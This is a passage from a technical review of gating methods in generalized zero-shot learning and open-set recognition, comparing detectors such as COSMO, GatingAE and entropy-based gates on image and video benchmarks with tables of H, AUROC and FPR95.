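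The working version replaces the product p(unseen) p(y|unseen) in the formula with the unseen expert's own estimate of the same quantity. In an example from Atzmon and Chechik, the gate gives the unseen group a probability of 0.55, while the unseen expert gives it 0.37. The smoothing therefore combines two estimates of the probability that the image belongs to an unseen class.

The next table gives H on the test sets. All rows use the same unseen expert, LAGO, a zero-shot model that works with groups of attributes.

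| System | Animals | SUN | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAGO with calibrated stacking | 54.5 | 31.9 | 47.9 |
| Basic soft gate (highest softmax score) | 57.7 | 37.3 | 46.8 |
| Learned gate, no smoothing | 64.3 | 39.7 | 49.1 |
| Basic gate with smoothing | 63.6 | 40.8 | 49.6 |
| COSMO (learned gate and smoothing) | 63.6 | 41.0 | 50.2 |

Either the learned gate or the smoothing alone gives most of the improvement, and using both adds little. On the animals, smoothing made the learned gate slightly worse. COSMO's lead over calibrated stacking is partly due to its separate expert for seen classes, since calibrated stacking (the first row) uses LAGO for all classes. The result also depends on the expert for unseen classes. With fCLSWGAN as that expert, COSMO's H was lower than fCLSWGAN's alone on three of four datasets, because cross-validation chose a poor operating point.

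Atzmon and Chechik also tested what the descriptions of the unseen classes contribute to the gate by removing the unseen expert's scores from the gate's inputs. H on the validation images fell from 56.8 to 52.8 on the animals, from 40.1 to 38.4 on SUN and from 44.8 to 43.8 on CUB. On SUN, the gate's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.61.

### Why joint training failed

Systems that combine several experts usually train the gate and the experts together. Atzmon and Chechik tried this on CUB, which has 100 species for training the experts, 50 held-out species and 50 real unseen species. Both attempts failed because the held-out species can't serve as both seen and unseen classes in the same training run.

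In one attempt, the seen expert was trained without the held-out species so that the gate had unseen examples. But the final test counts those species as seen, and the seen expert had never learned them. Accuracy on seen classes fell from 72.8% to 53%, about as expected for a classifier that can't name a third of the species, and H fell from COSMO's 50.2 to 26.3.

In the other attempt, the seen expert trained on all 150 species. That left no images of unseen classes, so the gate could not learn to tell seen classes from unseen ones. It found almost no unseen classes, with unseen accuracy at 0.1% and seen accuracy at 72.8%. The paper reports an H of 1.9, although those two accuracies give 0.2. Either value of H is very low.

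COSMO avoids the conflict by training in stages. It first trains the gate with the 50 species held out, then freezes the gate and retrains the experts on all 150, so the gate in the final system receives scores from somewhat different experts than the ones it was trained with.

### Distances to the nearest descriptions: GatingAE

*A Gating Model for Bias Calibration in Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (Kwon and AlRegib, 2022) introduces GatingAE, a gate that compares an image directly with the descriptions of both seen and unseen classes. GatingAE consists of two autoencoders, one for image features and one for attribute lists. Each compresses its input to 64 numbers and reconstructs the input from them.

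Training uses only seen classes and has three aims. First, each autoencoder should reconstruct its own input. Second, the image decoder should produce image features from a compressed attribute list, and the attribute decoder should produce attributes from a compressed image. Third, a compressed image should lie closer to the compressed attribute list of its own class than to those of other seen classes.

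For a test image, let D_S be the distance in the 64-dimensional space to the nearest seen description and D_U the distance to the nearest unseen one. The first novelty score is

r_latent = exp(D_S) / exp(D_U) = exp(D_S − D_U)

The gate labels the image unseen if the score is at least a threshold τ. Three hypothetical photographs, with τ set to 0.8, show why the gate uses both distances.

| Photograph | D_S | D_U | r_latent | Gate's answer |
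|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe (unseen) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.90 | unseen |
| Deer (seen) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.50 | seen |
| Blurred deer (seen) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.55 | seen |

The blurred deer is far from every description, so a gate that used D_S alone could not reject the giraffe without also rejecting the blurred deer. D_U alone doesn't work either, because the giraffe's value again falls between those of the two deer. Subtracting one distance from the other removes the effect of anything that moves an image away from all descriptions equally. On real images from AWA2, D_S alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 and D_U alone gave 0.46, while the ratio gave 0.93.

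Taking logarithms turns the gate's condition into D_S − D_U ≥ log τ. If each class's score is the negative of its distance, the left-hand side equals max f_u − max f_s, and the gate is calibrated stacking applied to distances, with γ = −log τ and a threshold of −γ. For example, τ = 0.8 gives γ ≈ 0.22.

Kwon and AlRegib's r_latent compares unseen-class scores with the biased scores of seen classes, although they argue that their gate works better because it avoids this comparison. Using r_latent only moves the point at which the decision changes. Their baseline without a gate picks the nearest of all the descriptions, which is the same rule with τ at 1.

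The second score works in the space of image features. The system decodes every description into the image features it implies, then measures how far the real image is from each (the sum of absolute differences). With C_i for that distance to class i, D_i for the distance in the compressed space and β for a weight, the combined score is

r_all = min over seen i of [C_i + β exp(D_i)] / min over unseen j of [C_j + β exp(D_j)]

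The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so this gate also has the form of calibrated stacking, but here each class's score is the negative logarithm of its bracket.

Kwon and AlRegib's baseline tests separate the contributions. The figures are H, and AWA1 is the original version of Animals with Attributes.

| System | CUB | SUN | AWA2 | AWA1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest description, no gate | 46.8 | 24.7 | 40.0 | 37.2 |
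| Gate on r_latent, nearest description within each group | 54.6 | 36.8 | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| The same gate, with a trained seen expert | 56.4 | 40.9 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Gate on r_all, with a trained seen expert | 56.4 | 41.4 | 67.2 | 65.6 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from moving the threshold. The second set of distances adds at most 1.2 points, and nothing on CUB, although it changes individual decisions. Kwon and AlRegib show two images that the combined score classifies correctly: a giraffe that is mistaken for a deer when only the image-feature distances are used, probably because of the similar fur, and a bobcat that is mistaken for a leopard when only the compressed distances are used.

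GatingAE beats COSMO by 0.4 points on SUN, 2.0 on AWA1 and 6.2 on CUB. The CUB difference can't be attributed to the gates alone, because GatingAE used descriptions derived from sentences about the birds, while COSMO's unseen expert, LAGO, can only use attributes.

### Training on synthetic unseen examples

Descriptions can also supply the training examples that a gate lacks. Mandal, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Generalized Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, did this for videos of human actions. They generate features, the numbers that a video network computes from a clip, and not the clips themselves. Their method has four steps:

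1. Train a generator on the seen actions. It takes random noise and a class description and outputs 8,192 numbers that should resemble the features of a real clip. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real features from generated ones, and the generator learns to defeat it. Extra terms in the loss require that another network can recover the description from the features, and that the features resemble real ones of the same class more than those of other classes.
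2. Give the generator the descriptions of the unseen actions, and collect the features it produces.
3. Train a detector on the real seen features and the synthetic unseen ones. It has one output per seen class and no output for "unseen".
4. Send a test clip to the unseen expert if the detector's output is too close to uniform.

The detector measures closeness to uniform by entropy, Ent(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, which is low when one class has most of the probability and highest when all classes have the same. Its loss is

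L = E_seen[Ent(p)] − E_synthetic[Ent(p)] + E_seen[−log p(correct class)]

Minimising L makes the detector's output peaked for real clips of seen classes and flat for synthetic clips of unseen classes. The last term trains the detector to classify clips among the seen classes, which speeds up training. With eight seen classes, a uniform output has an entropy of log 8, or 2.08. An output with 0.93 on one class and 0.01 on each of the other seven has an entropy of 0.39.

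The threshold is the average entropy over the seen training clips, so setting it requires no unseen data, real or synthetic.

Mandal and colleagues tested the method on three video datasets and averaged the results over 30 random divisions of the actions into seen and unseen. The table gives H when the class descriptions are word vectors.

| System | Olympic Sports (8 seen, 8 unseen) | HMDB51 (26 seen, 25 unseen) | UCF101 (51 seen, 50 unseen) |
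|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator (f-CLSWGAN), no gate | 46.1 | 32.7 | 32.4 |
| New generator, no gate | 47.4 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| New generator, yes/no detector | 49.8 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| New generator, entropy detector | 53.1 | 36.1 | 37.3 |

The paper's headline gains of 7.0, 3.4 and 4.9 points include the effect of the better generator. The entropy detector accounts for 5.7, 2.5 and 3.6 of those points. The detector also helps with richer descriptions, such as hand-made attributes on UCF101, where H rose from 45.5 to 49.4. The absolute figures may be somewhat too high, because the video network had already trained on Kinetics, another large collection of human actions, which may have included some of the "unseen" ones.

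The yes/no detector, an ordinary classifier with "seen" and "unseen" as its two outputs, performed worse than using no gate on the two larger datasets. Mandal and colleagues think the boundary between so many seen and unseen classes is too complex for it. The detector may also have learned to spot synthetic features, which would work in training if every seen example was real and every unseen one synthetic, but wouldn't help with real unseen clips. This would fit their remark that the detector also needed synthetic examples of the seen classes to perform reasonably.

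The full system errs towards "unseen". It put 92.2% of unseen clips but only 76.5% of seen clips in the right group on UCF101, and 88.7% and 71.6% on HMDB51. Roughly a quarter of the seen clips therefore received a label from the unseen list, which doesn't contain their correct classes. The threshold rule probably contributes to this, because it isn't set to achieve any particular acceptance rate and it uses training clips, on which a network is usually more confident than on new ones.

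*Out-Of-Distribution Detection for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (Wen, 2024) applied the same kind of detector to videos with sound. Its generator wasn't good enough to train classifiers for individual unseen classes, so Wen used the synthetic features only to train the gate, which doesn't need them to represent each class as exactly. Compared with AVCA, an earlier system with calibrated stacking, H rose from 6.31 to 11.16 on VGGSound, from 27.15 to 37.89 on UCF101 and from 12.13 to 14.38 on ActivityNet. Wen also changed both experts, so these gains can't all be attributed to the gate.

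It is unclear whether the synthetic features help. Liu and colleagues reran Wen's system and compared it with their own detector, which uses only seen data, keeping the unseen expert the same. Their detector scored higher on VGGSound (10.16 to 9.19) and UCF101 (41.38 to 37.96), and slightly lower on ActivityNet (14.26 to 14.46). The results are close, and Wen's published 11.16 on VGGSound is higher than either figure there. Most of Liu and colleagues' lead on that dataset also comes from accuracy on seen classes, which depends partly on the seen expert. Still, a gate given every unseen description in advance had no consistent advantage over one given none.

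### Adding an unseen class after training

The designs differ most when someone adds a class to the unseen list of a finished system.

| Gate | What its training requires | What a new unseen class requires | What sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated stacking | Seen classes only | A score built from its description | Held-out seen classes, or an assumed share of unseen inputs |
| COSMO | Seen classes, some of them held out | An unseen expert that covers it; the gate stays the same | Held-out seen classes |
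| GatingAE | Seen classes only | One pass of its description through the networks | Held-out seen classes |
| Mandal and colleagues | Seen classes and every unseen description | New synthetic features, then retraining of the detector and the unseen expert | Average entropy on seen training clips |

None of these gates needs a real example of an unseen class. The first three don't need the descriptions until they classify an input, though for COSMO this depends on which model it uses for the unseen classes. LAGO can work from a new attribute list, but fCLSWGAN has to generate features for the new class and retrain its classifier.

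*SMETA-ZSL*, the threat classifier, is designed for a field where new classes appear without warning. It assumes that the number and identity of new malware families are unknown during training, and that a description arrives later in an analyst's report. Mandal and colleagues' detector would have to be retrained after each report. *SMETA-ZSL* prepares for new families by withholding a random set of known classes at every training step, so that its map from program behaviour to text learns to handle classes it hasn't trained on.

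The gate compares an input's best match among the seen classes with its other matches among those classes, and doesn't use descriptions of the unseen classes. It can therefore flag inputs from a new class before anyone has described that class, although the expert for unseen classes can't name it until a description is available.

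## How well do gates detect unseen classes on their own benchmarks?

GZSL papers usually report H, which mixes the gate's mistakes with the experts'. A few also report AUROC and FPR95 for the gate alone. On photographs of animals, the best gates have an AUROC above 0.9, but most do much worse on birds and scenes. Even with an AUROC above 0.9, a gate can miss many unseen images. The best gate in the animal test below accepts nearly half of them when its threshold accepts 95% of the seen ones.

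### Animals, scenes and birds

The papers on COSMO (2018), the boundary gate on a sphere (2020) and GatingAE (2022) all use a test that Atzmon and Chechik devised. Like COSMO's training, the test uses held-out seen classes in place of real unseen ones. These are 13 animals, 65 scenes in SUN and 50 bird species in CUB. COSMO's gate learns from one portion of the validation images, and the scores come from the other.

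The simplest gate in the table applies a threshold to the seen expert's highest softmax score. "Temperature 3" means dividing the expert's raw scores by 3 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Random guessing would give an FPR95 of 95%.

| Gate | Animals: AUROC | Animals: FPR95 | SUN: AUROC | SUN: FPR95 | CUB: AUROC | CUB: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 0.867 | 67.9% | 0.609 | 92.8% | 0.741 | 82.4% |
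| Highest softmax score, temperature 3 | 0.886 | 56.8% | 0.610 | 92.3% | 0.734 | 79.6% |
| Boundary gate | 0.891 | 55.7% | 0.631 | 88.8% | 0.712 | 85.0% |
| COSMO without the unseen expert's scores | 0.888 | 56.4% | 0.610 | 92.2% | 0.742 | 80.1% |
| COSMO, temperature 1 | 0.889 | 59.1% | 0.755 | 77.5% | 0.817 | 73.1% |
| COSMO, temperature 3 | 0.925 | 45.5% | 0.777 | 77.5% | 0.820 | 72.0% |
| GatingAE | 0.894 | 55.0% | 0.779 | 76.2% | 0.970 | 15.6% |

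COSMO's best version accepts 45.5% of unseen animals, 72.0% of unseen birds and 77.5% of unseen scenes as seen. On scenes, the plain softmax threshold is barely better than guessing.

### Where COSMO's gain comes from

Without the unseen expert's scores, COSMO's AUROC falls from 0.777 to 0.610 on SUN, from 0.820 to 0.742 on CUB, and from 0.925 to 0.888 on Animals with Attributes.

Those lower figures are within 0.01 of the softmax threshold's figures at the same temperature. The learned weights on the seen expert's scores therefore add almost nothing, and nearly all of the gain comes from the unseen expert. On the animals, temperature matters about as much as the unseen expert does. The full gate gets only 0.889 there at temperature 1.

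GatingAE's results on real unseen classes are consistent with this. Kwon and AlRegib measured how well each of its distances works alone. The distance to the nearest seen description gives an AUROC of 0.511 on CUB and 0.546 on SUN, and the distance to the nearest unseen description gives 0.596 on CUB and 0.520 on SUN. All four are close to chance, but the ratio of the two distances gives 0.842 on CUB and 0.774 on SUN.

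### The 0.97 on birds

GatingAE's AUROC on CUB is much higher than COSMO's (0.970 vs. 0.820), but this may be because GatingAE used sentences describing the birds, while COSMO used attributes.

Both systems used attributes on the other two datasets, where GatingAE's AUROC was 0.002 higher than COSMO's on SUN and 0.031 lower on the animals. The sentences therefore probably account for most of the gap on birds. COSMO also works with fCLSWGAN, an unseen expert that accepts sentences, so a direct test is possible.

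The score of 0.970 also didn't hold for the real unseen species. Kwon and AlRegib, and Chen and colleagues, both report AUROC on the standard test sets, whose unseen classes were not used in training or tuning.

| Gate | AWA1 | AWA2 | SUN | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary gate | 0.859 | 0.878 | 0.640 | 0.759 |
| GatingAE | 0.918 | 0.940 | 0.783 | 0.841 |

Between validation and test, GatingAE's AUROC on CUB dropped from 0.970 to 0.841, and its H dropped from 74.9 to 56.4. On SUN and AWA1, its AUROC rose slightly. The drop on CUB might have happened because the network that converted the sentences to numbers had already trained on the validation species, but that is a guess.

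GatingAE scores higher than the boundary gate by about 0.06 on the animals, 0.08 on CUB and 0.14 on SUN. The boundary gate doesn't use descriptions of the unseen classes, so its larger deficits on CUB and SUN fit the pattern in COSMO's ablation. The two gates also differ in other ways, including the sentences on CUB.

### Why birds and scenes are harder

In the validation test, the boundary gate did worse on CUB than a plain softmax threshold. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations: a mismatch between training and test images, and a shortage of training images. Their evidence for the mismatch is that their seen expert classified only 48.4% of seen scenes correctly, but that could also happen if the scenes were hard to tell apart. The shortage is easier to verify, because the validation split leaves 2,938 training images for CUB (about 29 per species) and 6,700 for SUN (about 12 per scene).

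Both problems also affect gates that draw no boundaries around classes. The softmax threshold is one such gate, and its AUROC on SUN is just as poor. Every gate in the validation table that ignores the descriptions of the unseen classes gets between 0.60 and 0.64 on SUN and between 0.71 and 0.75 on CUB.

Atzmon and Chechik proposed similarity between classes as another possible cause after testing two general OOD detectors that were state of the art in 2018. The first, ODIN, uses a temperature and also shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises its highest softmax score, which is meant to raise the scores of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. The second, the ensemble of classifiers trained on left-out classes, uses a similar shift. On the GZSL benchmarks, the shift made detection worse with both methods. Separately, the ensemble overfit to its left-out classes.

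Atzmon and Chechik suggest two reasons:

- **The classes are too similar.** The black-throated blue warbler is a seen class in CUB and the cerulean warbler is an unseen one, and only a few fine details distinguish them. A small shift probably affects pictures of both in much the same way.
- **The classifier is too shallow.** GZSL benchmarks supply each image as a list of features from a fixed, pre-trained network. The best classifier for those features was a logistic regression, which has a single layer. ODIN and the ensemble were designed to compute the shift through a deep network.

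They didn't test these explanations separately. If depth were the problem, ODIN might work in a system that trained its whole network, whereas similar classes would cause trouble for any network. Müller and Hein's 2025 results support the similarity explanation, since their improved detector used modern deep networks and still accepted about half of the inputs from classes that resembled the seen ones.

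The boundary gate's result on FLO, a set of 102 kinds of flower, complicates this explanation. Chen and colleagues used 82 kinds as seen classes and 20 as unseen, and the gate's AUROC was 0.927, higher than on the animals, even though every class is a flower. FLO has about 80 images per class, compared with 59 in CUB and 20 in SUN, so the number of images may matter after all. Some kinds of flower also differ from each other in appearance much more than many of the warblers in CUB do.

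### Videos with sound

More recent detection figures come from Wen's 2024 comparison of three gates on video datasets. The datasets were VGGSound (276 classes of clips with distinctive sounds), the 51 classes of UCF101 that have audio, and ActivityNet (200 kinds of activity). All three gates used the same experts. The entropy detector and the yes/no detector were trained on synthetic features of the unseen classes. The figures are AUROC.

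| Gate | VGGSound | UCF101 | ActivityNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated stacking | 0.660 | 0.601 | 0.696 |
| Yes/no detector | 0.537 | 0.471 | 0.563 |
| Entropy detector | 0.726 | 0.877 | 0.671 |

The yes/no detector did worse than guessing on UCF101, rating real unseen clips as slightly more familiar than seen ones. Mandal and colleagues' yes/no detector had also done badly, probably for the same reasons.

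Wen also reports false positive rates for the entropy detector of 8.7% on UCF101, 26.6% on VGGSound and 33.9% on ActivityNet, at a threshold that accepts only 60% of seen clips. These rates aren't comparable to the FPR95 figures for images, which use a threshold that accepts 95% of seen inputs. At Wen's threshold, the gate would send 40% of seen clips to an expert that can't classify them correctly.

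For the complete system, Wen set the threshold at the average entropy of the seen training clips. This was close to the threshold that gave the highest H on all three datasets. The best thresholds were about 0.6 on VGGSound, 0.024 on UCF101 and 0.00095 on ActivityNet, so a threshold tuned on one dataset would not work on another.

Liu and colleagues reported better detection in 2025 with a gate that uses only seen data. It adds together two scores:

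1. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the seen expert's raw scores. If there are three classes, raw scores of 8, 1 and 0 give 8.0, while 2, 1 and 0 give 2.4. A high value suggests a seen class.
2. The residual score depends on the directions in which the features of seen clips vary most. The gate removes the part of a clip's features that lies along those directions and measures the length of what remains. A long remainder suggests an unseen class.

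| Score | VGGSound: AUROC | VGGSound: FPR95 | UCF101: AUROC | UCF101: FPR95 | ActivityNet: AUROC | ActivityNet: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.820 | 67.7% | 0.804 | 74.1% | 0.710 | 87.0% |
| Residual | 0.687 | 85.7% | 0.913 | 42.1% | 0.673 | 85.3% |
| Both | 0.843 | 66.2% | 0.954 | 33.9% | 0.776 | 80.6% |

Energy works better on VGGSound and residual works better on UCF101, but their sum beats both on every dataset. The 0.954 result on UCF101 shows that a gate can sometimes do very well without descriptions of the unseen classes. But on ActivityNet, the same gate accepts four in five unseen clips as seen.

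These figures aren't directly comparable with Wen's, because Liu and colleagues split the classes into seen and unseen differently and used much stronger features. The features came from CLIP and a similar model for sound, both trained on large collections of captioned material that may well have included many of the "unseen" activities. Liu and colleagues also chose, for each dataset, the number of directions that gave the highest AUROC. If they measured that AUROC on the test clips, the scores are a little too high, though AUROC changed little across a wide range of settings.

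### Better detection with a lower H

A gate with better detection scores doesn't always produce a better GZSL system. In the validation test on animals, GatingAE had a higher H than COSMO (62.7 vs. 56.8), although COSMO was the better detector on both AUROC and FPR95. On SUN, GatingAE had a marginally higher AUROC than COSMO but a lower H (38.8 vs. 40.1).

One reason is that H depends on the experts as well as the gate. Kwon and AlRegib suggest that GatingAE's features separate the classes better, which would help it classify the animals after gating. The COSMO figure also excludes COSMO's smoothing step, which Atzmon and Chechik turned off to test the gate alone.

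The way results are averaged can also change how gates rank. On ActivityNet, Liu and colleagues' gate detected unseen clips better than Wen's, despite its slightly lower H. Liu and colleagues point out that H weights classes equally, while AUROC weights clips equally, so a gate can raise its AUROC by doing well on the largest classes.

FPR95 is measured at the threshold where a gate accepts 95% of seen inputs, while GZSL researchers usually choose the setting that maximises H. On SUN, a hard gate using COSMO's scores at the 95% threshold would send only 22.5% of unseen scenes to the unseen expert, which would limit H to about 36 even if both experts were perfect. COSMO reached an H of 40.1 in validation with experts that make many mistakes, so its chosen setting must favour the unseen expert much more. In a deployed detector, that setting would produce many false alarms.

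Whether a gate raises H depends partly on the system it is combined with. Chen and colleagues combined theirs with f-VAEGAN, which generates features for the unseen classes and can classify inputs from all classes without a gate. The gate's test AUROC is in the last column.

| Dataset | H without the gate | H with the gate | Gate's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLO | 64.6 | 69.0 | 0.927 |
| AWA2 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 0.878 |
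| CUB | 53.6 | 49.8 | 0.759 |
| SUN | 41.3 | 37.0 | 0.640 |

Whether the gate helped or did harm depended on how well it detected unseen classes, but there is no fixed AUROC above which a gate is worthwhile. GatingAE's AUROC of 0.783 on SUN was enough for a large gain in H because the version without a gate was heavily biased towards the seen classes. f-VAEGAN is less biased to begin with, so a gate has less to correct and its own errors do more harm.

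### Gates from 2026

Two gates from 2026 belong to systems with good overall results, but those results are weaker evidence of how well the gates detect unseen classes. *SMETA-ZSL*, the threat classifier, beat earlier methods by an average of 10.8 points across seven benchmarks. Its new text and behaviour models contributed to that lead along with the gate.

The gate is easier to assess in the handwriting system from Chew and colleagues, which has to recognise 8,407 words, 7,898 seen and 509 unseen. The best version trains 21 models that turn an image of a word into a list of numbers, hiding a random tenth or so of the seen words from each model. For each model, 50 small networks vote on whether a word was in that model's training data. These networks learn from the hidden words and from synthetic points placed far from the seen words.

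H was highest when all 50 networks had to vote "seen", rather than a simple majority of 26. The individual networks must therefore label unseen words as seen far too often. With the unanimous rule, accuracy on unseen words rose from 77% to 93.1%, accuracy on seen words fell from 93% to 90.3%, and H rose from 84 to 91.7.

The improvement can't be credited to the gate alone, because the system combines the answers of 21 models and the baseline has only one. A version that needs less compute, with five models of 500 voting networks each, reached an H of 88.6. Chew and colleagues plot detection curves for that version, and its five groups of voting networks performed almost identically, but they don't report an AUROC to compare with the figures for images and video.

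## What does the gate do with an input that fits neither list?

A two-way gate has no correct route for an image of an unlisted class, such as the platypus. GZSL benchmarks don't test for this problem because every test image comes from one of the two lists, but deployed systems will receive such images. Kwon and AlRegib's system would give each one of these images one of its 50 listed names. Liu and colleagues still used the same two-way design for videos in 2025.

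### Distances of 50 and 48

Several gates compare an input's best match among the seen classes with its best match among the unseen ones. The result doesn't depend on whether either match is good. In this invented example, D_S and D_U are again the distances to the nearest seen and unseen descriptions.

| Photograph | D_S | D_U | D_S / D_U | exp(D_S − D_U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow (seen) | 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
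| Horse (unseen) | 10 | 5 | 2.00 | 148 |
| Half-hidden horse (unseen) | 6.25 | 6 | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| Platypus (unlisted) | 50 | 48 | 1.04 | 7.39 |

The cow and the first horse are clear cases. The platypus is far from every description, but it has the same ratio as the half-hidden horse, so no threshold on the ratio can separate them. GatingAE uses a plain ratio for its distances between image features and the exponential form for its compressed space. The exponential form is worse here because, with a threshold of 1, it labels the platypus "unseen" by a wider margin than the half-hidden horse.

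Any input far enough away will have a ratio close to 1. By the triangle inequality, D_S and D_U can't differ by more than the distance between the two descriptions involved. If that distance is 10 and D_U is 48, the ratio must be between 0.79 and 1.21. If D_U is 1,000 instead, the ratio must be between 0.99 and 1.01. The choice of expert then depends mainly on the input's direction.

Calibrated stacking has the same blind spot. The cow photograph in the earlier example scored 2.9 for "cow" and 1.5 for "horse", so its novelty score was −1.4. Suppose another image scores 6 points lower on every class. It gets −3.1 for "cow" and −4.5 for "horse", but its novelty score is still −1.4 and the answer is still "cow". In general, for any constant c,

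(max f_u + c) − (max f_s + c) = max f_u − max f_s

Adding a constant c to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so COSMO's gate and Mandal and colleagues' entropy detector lose this information too. COSMO also sets p(unseen) to 1 − p(seen), which leaves no probability for "neither". The energy score in Liu and colleagues' gate changes by exactly c, but the gate can still only choose between two experts.

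This cancellation stops GatingAE from labelling a blurred deer as unseen, but it also hides how far the platypus is from every description.

### Flagged as unseen, then named anyway

Gates that model only the seen classes can retain an input's absolute distance from those classes. The 2013 Gaussian gate would give a very low density to a platypus far from the seen classes, and the 2020 boundary gate would flag it if it fell outside the region of the nearest seen class. Both systems treat a flagged input as unseen, so they would send the platypus to the unseen expert, which might label it a seal. A test that scored only the gate would count this as a success because a platypus isn't a seen class, even though the user gets the wrong label.

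The simplest fix is to limit how far an input can be from the nearest description on either list. With a limit of 12, all the listed animals in the table pass and the platypus, at 48, gets the answer "neither". But a donkey, if unlisted, might land close enough to "horse" to pass, and a charcoal sketch of a cow might land at 20 and be wrongly rejected. An attacker can also craft an input to make a detector accept it.

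### Adding a third outcome

A gate's third outcome doesn't always mean that an input fits neither list. *Learning to Separate Domains in Generalized Zero-Shot and Open Set Learning* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2018) splits test inputs into known, unknown and uncertain groups. The uncertain group allows for doubt about the boundary between seen and unseen classes, but the system still runs recognition in all three.

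Geng, Tao and Chen (2019), in *Visual and Semantic Prototypes-Jointly Guided CNN for Generalized Zero-shot Learning*, proposed generalized open-set recognition, in which the system has descriptions of the seen classes only. (The survey *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) had used the same name for a task in which the system must also name the new class.) Their network has two branches. One maps an image into a space where each seen class has a learned centre, and the other predicts the image's attributes. The system then works in three steps:

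1. Turn the squared distances to the centres into probabilities, with p(class) proportional to exp(−γd²), where γ is a positive constant.
2. Compute the entropy of those probabilities. If it is below a threshold, return the seen class with the nearest centre.
3. Otherwise return "unknown class" together with the predicted attributes.

For a platypus, the output might be "unknown class: brown, furry, swims", which is more useful to a person than a bare rejection. But the entropy depends on the differences between squared distances to the centres, so it can be low even for an input far from all of them. With two centres, the squared distances differ by 72 for an image at distances of 3 and 9, and by 196 for an image at distances of 48 and 50, so the more distant image gets the lower entropy and the name of a seen class. The method therefore works only if the network maps unfamiliar images between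 the centres.

### Open zero-shot learning

*Learning without Seeing nor Knowing* (Marmoreo, Davila Carrazco and colleagues, 2021) defined open zero-shot learning, in which a system must classify inputs from seen and unseen classes and reject inputs from classes on neither list. Its benchmarks make half of the unseen classes in existing datasets unlisted by removing their descriptions. Animals with Attributes, for example, is split into 40 seen, five unseen and five unlisted animals.

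One experiment used f-CLSWGAN to generate synthetic features for the unseen classes, then trained a classifier on these and the real features of the seen classes. It compared an ordinary softmax, which can't reject anything, with OpenMax, which adds an output for rejection. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images given a label for which that label is correct) and recall (the share of images that should get a label that do get it).

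| Dataset | Unlisted images that OpenMax rejected | OpenMax's rejections that were correct | F1 on unseen classes: softmax | F1 on unseen classes: OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 22.5% | 70.9% | 70.4 | 74.9 |
| CUB | 3.4% | 70.2% | 64.5 | 68.5 |
| FLO | 18.3% | 81.4% | 52.6 | 53.8 |

The published table has the two rejection columns the other way round, and its caption describes OpenMax as having high recall and low precision. That can't be right, because for CUB with a second generator, tf-VAEGAN, OpenMax would have caught 40% of the unlisted birds with only 0.8% of its rejections correct. This would take more than 70,000 rejections, and CUB has 11,788 images. The paper's text also gives a recall of about 22% on the animals, which agrees with the corrected order.

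OpenMax therefore missed more than three-quarters of the unlisted images on all three datasets, and nearly all of them on CUB. With the stronger generator, tf-VAEGAN, F1 on the unseen animals rose to 76.0, but the share of unlisted animals that OpenMax rejected fell to 18.8%.

Marmoreo and colleagues then gave the classifier synthetic examples to reject, made by mixing the features of two listed classes, such as a horse and a seal. With f-CLSWGAN, this raised the harmonic mean of seen and unseen F1 from 58.2 to 62.0 on the animal dataset, but by less than a point on each of the other three datasets. The harmonic mean penalises a system for giving an unlisted image a listed name, but doesn't measure rejection directly.

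### Imagining descriptions of unlisted classes

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarial Semantic Embeddings for Zero-Shot Recognition in Open Worlds*, generate descriptions of imaginary classes instead. Their method, ASE, starts from the real description ã of a listed class and looks for a fake description â that minimises

T log Σ_i exp(φ_i(p̂)/T) + β‖â − ã‖

Here p̂ is the set of image features that a generator produces from the fake description, φ_i(p̂) is an existing classifier's score for listed class i, and T and β are constants. The first term pushes down the scores of all the listed classes, and the last keeps the fake description close to the real one. With T = 1, the first term is the same formula as Liu and colleagues' energy score, so it measures how well the features match the listed classes overall. ASE generates features from many such descriptions and uses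 them to train a classifier with an extra "unknown" output.

The next table gives AUROC for detecting unlisted classes when the test contains seen, unseen and unlisted classes. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced GCM-CF, which generates a version of the input with its class attributes changed to those of a given class and checks whether the result still resembles the input.

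| Detector | CUB | AWA2 | FLO | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 0.662 | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.605 |
| GCM-CF with highest softmax score | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.757 | 0.606 |
| ASE | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.791 | 0.618 |

ASE has the highest AUROC on every dataset, but its FPR95 is still between 69% and 88%. Detection is much easier when the unlisted classes come from another dataset. In a test with 25 unseen bird species, ASE's AUROC was 0.80 when the unlisted classes were other birds, and between 0.97 and 1.00 when they were animals, flowers or scenes from other datasets.

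Current detectors also perform poorly on unlisted classes from the same collection. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation set for images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, and found 655 that annotators could confidently name. No combination of model and detector they tried had an FPR95 below 51%, and the best result for a classifier trained on ImageNet labels was 64.4%. These images are unusually hard, since ImageNet's original labellers had already mislabelled them and more than half show close relatives of a listed class. But they come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't rely on differences between collections.

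*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) shows that risk for detectors fitted with OOD examples. As the detectors became more elaborate, their reported scores improved on new images from the OOD datasets used for fitting, but not on an OOD dataset that was left out. The detectors had learned to recognise the particular datasets they were fitted with.

### A known class in a new style

A detector that relies on appearance will also flag known classes that look different. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that leading detectors performed considerably worse when the tests included known classes in new styles. Researchers disagree about when such flags are mistakes.

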